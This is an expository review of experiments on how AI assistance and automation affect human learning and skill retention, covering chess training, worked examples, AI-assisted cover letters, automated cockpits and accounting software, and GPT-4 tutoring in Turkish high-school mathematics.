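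After 12 weeks, the players with the button had improved less than half as much as those without it (30 percent versus 64 percent), Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The article does not give the scale for these percentages, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either figure alone. The groups still differed in tests several weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*.

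During training, the players with the button did better at first. They asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 per game in the last, when they were asking on every third or fourth move. The other players improved steadily and eventually played the training games as well as the button group did with its extra help.

Unlike the students who trusted rereading, many of these players knew that the easier method was worse for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many also said that pressing the button made training less rewarding. When asked how they would prefer to train in future, 40 percent of the button group chose no tips at all, the most popular option. Glessmer suggests that they wanted to be spared the temptation. If so, warnings alone will not stop people from overusing AI.

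Having the button hurt players less if they had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but it still hurt them. It did not hurt stronger players any less than weaker ones.

The button group also played 24 percent fewer training games, so its smaller gain may come partly from practising less. If improvement is roughly proportional to the number of games played, 24 percent fewer games would reduce a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, still well above the button group's 30 percent. On that assumption, players with the button also learned less from each game.

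Both groups in the experiment had AI help, and both improved more than club members who did not take part, so the experiment does not show that AI training as a whole was harmful. The comparison with other club members is weak evidence for the programme, since people who sign up for 12 weeks of training may be keener than those who do not. Since both groups improved, the harm from the button was that players who had it gained less skill than they could have. Nobody in the experiment is reported to have lost ability, so it is not an example of the "skill atrophy" that INSEAD Knowledge warns of. The results do not show whether such help would erode the play of someone who had stopped improving years ago.

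The researchers randomly assigned the button, but other studies let people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Slower people may have been more likely to ask, so the gap is weak evidence of how the help affected them. The people who asked for help did, however, perform better with AI than they later did alone.

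### Feedback after a move and answers before it

The chess results look like what the guidance hypothesis predicts. Help was always available, performance rose during practice, and players came to rely on the help and did worse without it. But the hypothesis is about feedback, and both chess groups received feedback after their moves in important positions. The players who learned most got it throughout the 12 weeks. So the experiment gives no reason to think that an AI system that checks every attempt would harm learning.

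The button supplied a move before the player had found one, which feedback cannot do. Someone who is told that a lever movement was too short has still made the movement, but a chess player who copies a revealed move has not searched for it, weighed it against others or found out whether their own choice would have been good. In this respect the button is closer to the reading condition in a generation experiment, where people see the answer instead of producing it.

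Physical guidance is a closer parallel in movement research. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people learn to move a lever to a target. For some, a stop blocked the lever at the right place, so they could hardly miss. People who had the stop on most attempts were accurate in practice but did poorly on later tests without it. With the stop in place, they didn't need to judge where the movement should end, which was the skill they were supposed to learn.

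Noticing when the next move is important is part of playing chess well, and even the alerts did this for the players. Players get no such alerts in a tournament. Both groups had the alerts, so the experiment cannot show whether players would have learned more or less without them. A programmer whose AI assistant marks every suspicious line might similarly lose practice at spotting such lines, even if the programmer fixes each one unaided.

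According to INSEAD Knowledge, the loss in learning was linked to requests for help in positions that were challenging but within the player's ability. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. We would expect this if the harm came from skipping attempts that could have succeeded, because players learn little from finding an obvious move or working on a position that is too hard for them. However, the players chose when to ask, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups.

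Poulidis and his colleagues put much of the blame on letting learners control the help. Movement research gives some reason to doubt that control is harmful in itself. In many experiments, people who decided when to receive feedback learned more than people who got the same feedback without a choice. McKay and colleagues (2022) concluded that this benefit may be close to zero after accounting for selective publication, but that would still not be a large harm. However, the learners in those experiments could only ask how an attempt had gone, while the chess players could ask what to do next.

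Students have also done well with AI help on demand. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments on physics learning. In one, with 266 students, high achievers scored 0.38 standard deviations higher when they had full control over when to get AI feedback. In the other, 121 students had to use the system, and AI hints raised low achievers' scores by 0.67 standard deviations. Subgroup results like these are more likely to be flukes than results for all students, but they make it hard to blame the chess result on learner control alone. A student given a hint about how to approach a physics problem still has to solve it, whereas a chess player shown a move can play it at once.

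Chess also makes copying unusually easy. The program nearly always finds a better move than the player, and following it brings a visible reward. Glessmer suggests that AI might help people learn more when it offers points to consider instead of one correct answer, since the learner would still have to judge them. Much professional work has no single best answer, but an AI system can still produce a finished contract or piece of software that looks good enough to use.

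## When a worked example or model answer teaches more than an attempt

The chess players who could look up the best move learned less than those who had to find it, but beginners in algebra often learn more from reading solutions than from working them out. Experiments on worked examples are some of the best evidence that more effort doesn't always mean more learning. Newer experiments on cover letters suggest that a model answer written by AI can also teach more than an attempt.

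### Worked examples in algebra

In 1985, Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on how people learn to rearrange equations. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. This fitted the view that skill in algebra depends on schemas, which are remembered patterns linking a type of problem to the steps that solve it. Similarly, in earlier chess research, masters who saw a position from a real game for about five seconds could put most of the pieces back from memory, but they did no better than weaker players when the pieces were placed randomly.

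The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help students build such schemas. Some students studied a solved equation and then solved a similar one, while others solved both. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and the students who had studied examples solved later problems of the same kind faster and with fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, both groups had equal study time. Those who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*.

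Students who had studied examples did better than the others only on problems with exactly the same structure as the examples, and had no advantage on problems that varied even modestly. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know the general rules of algebra only through a few specific patterns, and may need a lot of practice with different problems before they can apply the rules more widely.

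### Cognitive load and element interactivity

Suppose that a student has to rearrange *a = ag + b* to express *a* in terms of the other letters. A worked example shows three steps:

1. Subtract *ag* from both sides: *a − ag = b*
2. Take out the common factor: *a(1 − g) = b*
3. Divide by *1 − g*: *a = b/(1 − g)*

A beginner without the example might subtract *b* from both sides and then divide by *g*, which gives *(a − b)/g = a*. Both steps are valid, but *a* is still on both sides. The student now has to remember the goal, compare it with the new equation, and decide whether to continue or go back.

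Psychologists call this strategy means-ends analysis. At each point, people look for a move that seems to bring them closer to the goal. Likourezos and Kalyuga explain that this places a heavy load on the working memory of inexperienced learners. Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, and it has room for very little. According to cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed after these experiments, the search can take up so much working memory that students solve the problem without noticing the pattern that would help them solve the next one.

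In the theory, material has high element interactivity when a learner has to consider several parts of it together. This is the kind of complexity at issue in the dispute over the testing effect. This equation has high element interactivity because, to choose the right first step, a learner has to see that *a* appears twice, that one *a* is multiplied by *g*, and that the goal is a single *a* on its own.

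A mathematician sees the whole equation as one familiar pattern, in which the unknown appears twice, so its terms have to go on one side. Element interactivity therefore depends on what the learner already knows. This makes the theory hard to test, because researchers cannot measure element interactivity just by counting the symbols in a problem.

The same example shows why the benefit may not carry over to different problems. A student who has learned the three steps can apply them to *x = xm + n*, which differs only in its letters. To solve *a = (a + b)/c*, the student first has to multiply both sides by *c*. The same steps then work, but a student who has only memorised them may not see that.

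### Why examples stop helping

Worked examples lose their advantage as learners become more skilled, and eventually solving problems teaches them more. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller found it in 2001 among trade apprentices, who learned more from worked examples at first but more from problem solving once they had more experience with the material.

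People who already have a schema don't need to search for each step, so an example saves them little mental work. Reading it can even add work, because they have to check a familiar procedure against someone else's version. They also miss a chance to recall the steps themselves.

One solution is to give complete examples first and then leave out more and more of the steps. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments with such faded examples in a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that guides students through problems. In the first, students with the examples acquired about as much skill and understanding as students using the standard program, in less time. The examples also saved time in the second. The comparison with a guided program matters because critics had suggested that worked examples look good only when compared with leaving students to struggle alone.

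Examples may also help more in the short term. In an experiment by Lewis and Barron, people who had watched a demonstration solved an assembly problem faster than people who had practised by discovery. A week later, the groups did equally well.

Maier and colleagues argue that a worked solution from an AI system removes the effort that lasting learning depends on. This is a good argument for learners who could have solved the problem, but a complete beginner may gain little from that effort. However, Sweller and Cooper's students had to solve a similar problem straight after each example, a step that someone skips when they copy a chatbot's solution and move on.

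### Productive failure

The education researcher Manu Kapur recommends letting students fail before teaching them. In two experiments published in 2014, some secondary school students tried to invent a way to measure how consistently footballers scored goals, then had their first lesson on standard deviation. Other students had the lesson before solving problems. Both groups learned to do the calculation well, but those who tried the problem first understood the concept better and applied it better to new problems.

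In the second experiment, some students studied other people's failed solutions before the lesson instead of attempting the problem. They did better than the students who had started with the lesson, but no better than those who had made their own attempts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing why plausible ideas fail.

In 2021, Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies of this kind and found that attempting problems first had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over starting with instruction. But starting with instruction worked better for children in second to fifth grade.

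Kapur's results conflict less with the research on worked examples than they seem to. His students received the correct solution after their failed attempts, so they did not have to learn only from solving problems. They gained in understanding and transfer, while the algebra students became faster and more accurate on one kind of problem. Teenagers who know about averages and graphs can also produce several sensible measures of consistency, whereas a beginner in algebra may not know how to start.

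Some disagreement remains about whether learners should try a problem before seeing a worked example. In experiments that varied the order, students who solved a problem first learned less than those who saw the example first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller reported a similar result in 2020 for primary school children learning about the energy efficiency of light bulbs. The best explanation for the mixed results is that trying first helps people who know enough to make a reasonable attempt and who then get a full explanation, while other learners do better starting with an example. An AI's explanation may therefore be more useful before an attempt in an unfamiliar subject and after one in a familiar subject.

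### Hearing sounds without practising

Students think while they read an example, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from exposure to good solutions. Experiments on hearing separate the effects of thinking and exposure more clearly. In *Enhancing perceptual learning by combining practice with periods of additional sensory stimulation*, Wright, Sabin and colleagues (2010) studied how adults learn to hear small differences in the pitch of tones. Participants heard two sounds, each made of two very short tones, and said which sound was lower.

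Wright (2014), in *Induction of auditory perceptual learning*, reports that people who made 900 pitch judgements a day improved, but those who made 360 a day for six days ended up no better than people with no training. Another group heard the same standard sound in 900 trials a day but judged the length of the gap between its tones. They became better at judging gaps, but exposure to the sound alone did not improve their pitch judgements.

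Exposure did help when people also practised. Participants who practised too little to improve from practice alone improved if they also heard more of the tones while doing something else, even a written task. The extra tones helped whether they came before, between or after the practice periods, but only if they had the same frequency as the tones in the practice task. They helped less when they came 15 minutes after practice and not at all four hours after it.

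Each group in Wright's summary had only about six to ten people, and exposure can sometimes help without practice. *The role of alpha-rhythm states in perceptual learning* describes an experiment in which 20 minutes of rapid pulses to a fingertip improved its sense of touch, though the participants did nothing. Distinguishing tones or touches is also very different from writing a contract. Still, the hearing experiments raise the possibility that good models could replace some, but not all, of a learner's practice. Sweller and Cooper's mixture of examples and problems fits this idea.

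### Saving a file and remembering the next one

Outside help may also free up mental capacity for other things. Storm and Stone (2015) had people study a list of words in a computer file, either save the file or close it without saving, and then study a second file. People remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first. The benefit disappeared when saving seemed unreliable, and when the first list was too short to interfere much with the second.

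*Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Runge and colleagues. After saving a list of words, people remembered the next list better and did better at arithmetic that relied on working memory, probably because they no longer had to keep the first list in mind.

People may remember less of what they save. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

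One experiment in the same paper has failed to replicate. In the original, people were slower to name the print colour of computer-related words such as "Google" after difficult trivia questions, apparently because the questions had made them think of searching online. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, as part of a project that retested 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. Their result is a reason to doubt that hard questions automatically make people think of search engines, but it is little evidence about whether people remember saved information less well, which a separate experiment tested. In 2021, Schooler and Storm found worse memory for saved information, but only when people had experienced the saving process as reliable.

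The benefit of saving things is not automatic either. Fabrizio and colleagues ran seven experiments in which 892 students looked at works of art and took screenshots of some of them. Taking a screenshot clearly harmed memory for the picture. It did not improve students' memory for where they had seen the picture, their arithmetic or their recognition of later pictures. Students did recall slightly more of a second set of pictures, but only under particular conditions and with very lenient scoring. Most of the experiments did not ask students to memorise anything, so taking screenshots may have saved them little effort.

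These studies measured memory for facts and pictures, usually within a single session. They make it plausible that a programmer who leaves the details of a command to an AI system can concentrate better on the design of a program. The programmer may also remember the command less well, and will benefit only if they use the freed attention to learn something worthwhile.

### Practising cover letters with AI

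In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn to write better from AI. They first released the experiments under the title *Learning not cheating*. The participants were adults recruited online, and about three quarters had college degrees. They first edited a badly written cover letter for two minutes and read a short lesson on five principles of effective writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate.

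The first experiment had 2,238 participants. One group then rewrote another letter alone, a second did so with an AI tool that could rewrite the letter for them, and a third skipped this practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, with a bonus for good work. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the letters from 0 to 10 on each principle. Its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

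| Group | Score during practice | Score on the unaided test | Score one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | – | 4.41 | 4.73 |
| Practice without AI | 4.58 | 4.53 | 4.79 |
| Practice with AI | 6.05 | 5.01 | 5.34 |

Practising with AI improved performance during practice by 1.01 standard deviations compared with practising alone. The advantage fell to 0.38 on the unaided test and was 0.41 a day later. About 13 percent of the people invited to the delayed test did not take it, and the rate was similar in all three groups.

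People who practised with AI typed less and rated their effort at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for those who practised alone. But both groups practised for nearly seven minutes, and the small difference in time could be due to chance. About 95 percent of the AI group edited the tool's text before submitting it, which is more active than just accepting a good letter.

Another experiment, with 2,003 participants, tested whether even this activity was necessary. It found that, for this task, seeing a good example taught people more than practising alone. A third of the participants only looked at an AI-written letter, which they could not edit. They spent about three minutes less than the people who practised alone, but scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the unaided test and did as well as those who had practised with the tool.

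The evidence that this second result lasted is weaker. In follow-up tests a day later, pooled across three batches, the advantage over practising alone was 0.32 for people who had seen the example and 0.29 for those who had used the tool. In the one batch Lira and colleagues had registered in advance, the advantages were 0.29 and 0.07, and either could be due to chance.

In a further experiment, 2,997 participants wrote a letter alone and later revised it with the AI tool, a professional editor's comments and rewrite, or Google Search. The AI group scored highest on the unaided test. But other people, who imagined they were hiring and chose between pairs of letters, liked letters from the AI and editor groups about equally.

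### What people learned from the model letters

These results do not contradict the generation effect. In experiments on that effect, people ended up with the right answer whether they produced the word or read it. People who rewrote a cover letter alone usually produced a mediocre letter and never saw a good version. They also scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had not practised, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI example was therefore better than one unsuccessful attempt, but it might not have been better than several attempts with good feedback.

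Much of what people learned was easy to see on the page. In the first experiment, formatting such as bold type and highlighting accounted for nearly half of the test advantage over practising alone, and ease of navigation for another quarter. People improved much less in their use of short words and simple sentences. Someone can notice bold type and headings in one example and use them in the next letter, but learning to judge which experience will interest an employer probably takes longer.

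The difference was also modest for human readers. In the experiment with the uneditable example, people choosing whom to interview preferred letters by participants who had seen the example in 52 percent of comparisons, against 47 percent for letters by those who had practised alone. Seeing the example helped and took three minutes less, but the benefit was much less striking than the difference in scores.

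In this case, practising with AI was easier than practising alone and taught people more, but those who used AI did not think they had learned more. Lira and colleagues also asked 150 outsiders to predict the result of the first experiment, and 65 percent wrongly expected practice without AI to work better.

Lira and colleagues caution that examples may be less useful in mathematics and programming, where a final answer often does not show how someone reached it. Readers can see most of what makes a cover letter good, but they cannot tell from a chess move which alternatives a strong player rejected. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* supports this distinction with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill. However, people chose how much reasoning to do, so the second finding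 does not prove that the reasoning caused the gain.

Model answers could be useful in jobs where the finished work shows how to do it, as with the replies AI suggests to customer support agents. But participants in the cover-letter experiments used AI only once, and nobody tested them more than a day later. The expertise reversal effect suggests that they would gain less from their twentieth model letter than from their first, and would eventually learn more by writing the letter themselves.

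## Airline pilots and accountants after years of automation

People who practise cover letters or chess with AI are still building a skill. An airline captain who learned to fly by hand but now mostly supervises an autopilot may lose a skill through lack of use. Psychologists usually study skill decay by teaching people something, having them stop, and testing them weeks or months later. But when a machine takes over part of a job, people usually keep supervising the work and sometimes still do it themselves.

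### How fast unused skills fade

In the early 1900s, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then resumed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes several such experiments that researchers ran on themselves. They usually found that they had got worse but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it, as the Bjorks' account of memory predicts.

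Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results on skill decay in 1998. According to Tatel, they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. But half of their results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year, so the figure for long gaps is very uncertain.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's analysis, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month a skill went unused, which would add up to nearly one standard deviation in a year. Speed fell by 0.06 a month. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

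This analysis covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Mental skills, such as diagnosing a fault or interpreting a tax rule, may fade faster. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. A smaller meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in 2013 found a loss of 0.35 for mainly mental tasks and a slight gain for mainly physical ones.

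The evidence is mixed on whether a well-practised skill lasts longer than a barely learned one. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that people who kept practising after they could already do a task retained 0.63 standard deviations more. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this benefit, though 87 percent of their studies did not report enough detail to check.

Whether automation erodes a skill may depend on the kind of skill. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls held up well if they had learned it thoroughly, but they got much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues examined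 whether the same difference appears in pilots who kept flying but left much of the work to automation.

### Airline pilots with the automation switched off

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and steers it along a planned route. Each pilot flew with a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

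The researchers tested how well the pilots handled the aircraft with progressively less automation. In one condition, the autopilot flew. In another, the pilots flew by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In the hardest condition, they had neither and flew using the basic instruments.

The pilots coped well. During the descent, they almost never went off course in any condition. They strayed from an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 8 percent of cases with the autopilot, 23 percent with the flight director alone and 15 percent with neither, but these differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble after breaking off a landing, when a lot happens quickly, and missed the assigned speed in 38 percent of cases in one of the two manual conditions and 6 percent in the other. All 16 had trained extensively in flying without these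 aids, but only two still practised it even sometimes.

Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, as pilots did before such computers existed. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it. Their mistakes came later, when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where they would have to abandon the landing. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Keeping track of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work", Casner told Inside Science, a science news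 service.

The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly turning off the warnings that would normally identify the fault.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
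| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with a working one. All five who did not check the other altimeters failed to hold their altitude. The airspeed failure was harder because no working airspeed indicator remained. Half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, but the others set it off 4 to 13 times before resolving the problem.

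These results fit the split that Mengelkoch and colleagues found in 1971, but they are weaker evidence of decay. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so some may never have navigated well by radio beacon. There was also no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying without the computers, and an error in holding speed is hard to compare with an error in following a chart. The 1971 study tested the same people before and after a break, so its results make decay the more likely explanation for the pilots' trouble with navigation.

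### Pilots whose minds wandered

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the autopilot flew, 12 percent when they followed the flight director and 7 percent when they had neither. The pilots evidently spent some of the time automation saved on unrelated thoughts, although automation is supposed to free them to think ahead.

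Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Mind-wandering had no clear link with how well pilots held their course, speed and altitude.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep practising in their heads if they follow along while the computer navigates, but not if they think about other things. That would explain the correlations, but a simpler explanation could also be that distractible people make more mistakes in any demanding test. The correlations are also imprecise, since with 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Testing the practice explanation would require an experiment that assigns some pilots to follow the computer's work closely for months and then compares their unaided navigation with that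 of other pilots.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

Accountants at a firm in northern Europe unintentionally went through something like the pilots' test. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reported that the firm withdrew a specialised program in 2015 after using it for over a decade. A fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), gives the period as seven years, starting in 2008.

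The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation, but the rules for doing so differ between a company's accounts and its taxes. Someone has to track the gap between the two figures for every asset, because small mismatches build up over the years and become hard to trace. The accountants entered the purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and filled in the tax form.

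Managers then replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no such function, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how. Clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences, which the old program had done automatically. Some of the accountants had not known this step was necessary, so they could not include it when they listed the features they wanted in the new system.

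The accountants lacked skills for different reasons. One had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had since forgotten much of it, which is skill decay. Another started after the program was in place and never learned to work without it, which is failure to acquire. The firm's managers would have seen the same errors from both.

For years nobody noticed the loss of skill, mainly because the program worked well. The tax agency had few complaints about the firm's reports, and when officials asked a question, the program had usually generated an answer that the accountants could copy. The program also provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One accountant recalled paying little attention in training on new tax rules because the vendor would build them into the software. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's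 knowledge up to date, but it did not test the others. That employee left soon after the decision to withdraw the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. People who trust a reliable system pay less attention to the task, so their skills decline and they depend on the system even more. Managers see good results, so they have no obvious reason to pay for training. The accountants broke the circle only when they had to. They worked backwards from the old program's spreadsheets, studied the law, wrote manuals and took compulsory courses, and the firm paid the program's vendor to help with the worst cases. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

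The study covers one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers relied on their recollections and did not test their skills before, during or after the years of automation. Some of the trouble probably came from a new system that lacked a necessary function, which would have made work harder even for accountants who had kept up their skills. The researchers also found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally, and they would have had no reason to write about a firm that switched software without difficulty. The case is good evidence that workers and managers can fail to notice a serious loss of skill for years, but it does not show how often that happens.

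The old program also followed fixed rules and rarely made mistakes. People who use a less reliable AI system may have more reason to check its work, and may keep more of their skill by doing so.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general problem decades earlier, mostly with examples from industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But a failure usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal after a long period with little practice.

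Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect the operator to struggle. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge that people seldom use is also harder to recall. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to build that picture.

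Watching closely is not much of a solution, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Bainbridge would have expected the mind-wandering among Casner's pilots.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and still drew on that experience, but their successors would lack it. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their pilots flew well by hand because they had once trained thoroughly, so the result may not hold for future pilots who receive less of that training.

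*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and does not estimate how much skill people lose. Its argument applies only where people remain responsible for the difficult cases. Losing a skill may do no harm if the machine can shut down safely when it fails, or if nobody will need the skill again. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

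### Practising without the automation

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impossible. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised them to also teach general strategies for handling the unexpected. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

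*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* describes a working group's recommendation that pilots get opportunities to practise flying by hand and that training and checks cover this skill directly. In February 2022, Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had drafted guidelines suggesting more manual flying. The FAA's final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practices for airlines.

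Some evidence suggests that occasional practice slows decay. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists chances to use a skill during the gap as one possible influence on how fast it fades. Tatel also cites a study of physicians in which how often they used a skill had a correlation of 0.60 with their proficiency at it, though better physicians may also get more of the relevant cases. However, research on soldiers suggests that simple refresher exercises often do not restore forgotten procedures.

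Casner's results give little direct support for practice as a remedy. Pilots who had recently practised flying by hand were not reliably better at it during the descent and approach, and those who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. With so few pilots in the study, only a large benefit would have shown up. Casner and colleagues suspect that practice with instrument problems covers a few familiar faults and so does not prepare pilots for others.

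What pilots practise may matter as much as how often they practise. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the flight management computer on mostly practises flying by hand, the skill that held up best in the simulator. To keep their navigation skills, pilots would have to navigate without the computer, or at least work out the next step before checking it. None of the 16 pilots reported practising with radio beacons alone. After its crisis, the accounting firm tried to protect the equivalent skill. It automated some of the repetitive work again but expected the accountants to solve problems within the team and turn to the team leader only as a last resort.

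## Mathematics practice with an AI that gives answers

Researchers can run more controlled studies with learners than they could with the pilots and accountants, because they can randomly assign who practises with AI. Mathematics suits these experiments because answers are clearly right or wrong and a chatbot can supply them in seconds.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

In the autumn of 2023, two of the researchers who later ran the chess experiment tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports results for nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

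Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. A teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means.

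The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. Students in the control group used their textbook and notes. Others had a chat window called GPT Base, which looked and worked much like ChatGPT. Its hidden prompt included the problem and instructed the model to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. As a result, students who asked for an answer usually got one.

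The remaining students had GPT Tutor. For each problem, its instructions also included the correct solution, common student mistakes and the teachers' advice on responding to them. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, start with the smallest possible hint and never give the full solution.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores behind the published percentages. The scores in the table are out of 100, and those for the AI groups are adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.

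| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the control group, students scored 48 percent higher in practice with GPT Base and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Because the average score was so low, this was a difference of only 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The data are compatible with a loss of about 1 to 10 points.

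GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but made almost no difference to their exam scores. The estimate is fairly precise, with plausible effects ranging from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The hints avoided the harm, but students who had them learned no more than students who struggled through the same problems with a textbook.

Both versions also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

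The students misjudged the effects, much like the people who felt they had learned more from a polished lecture. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, though they had not.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured how much students had learned from about an hour of work, not how much they retained. It also covered only the topics they had just practised. The result is good evidence that the students with GPT Base gained less skill than their classmates, but not that they became worse at mathematics than they were before the lesson.

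### Wrong answers or copied answers

GPT-4 often got the practice problems wrong. The most common message from students with GPT Base was "What is the answer?", so Bastani and colleagues sent that message ten times for each of the 57 problems. The model answered correctly 51 percent of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of its answers, and in another 8 percent it used the right method but made arithmetic errors.

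Students could have done worse on the exam because GPT Base taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers and so got less practice. Each exam problem was paired with a practice problem, so the researchers could look for signs of both. If wrong methods were the cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems paired with practice problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong. Students did do worse on those practice problems, but not reliably worse on the matching exam problems.

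Other results also suggest that many students with GPT Base were copying. High school students can usually do arithmetic, so if they had been reading the solutions, they should have caught more of GPT Base's arithmetic errors than its reasoning errors. But both kinds of error lowered their practice scores by about the same amount. Students with GPT Tutor also sent more messages than those with GPT Base, spent 13 percent more time in the chat and more often offered an attempt of their own.

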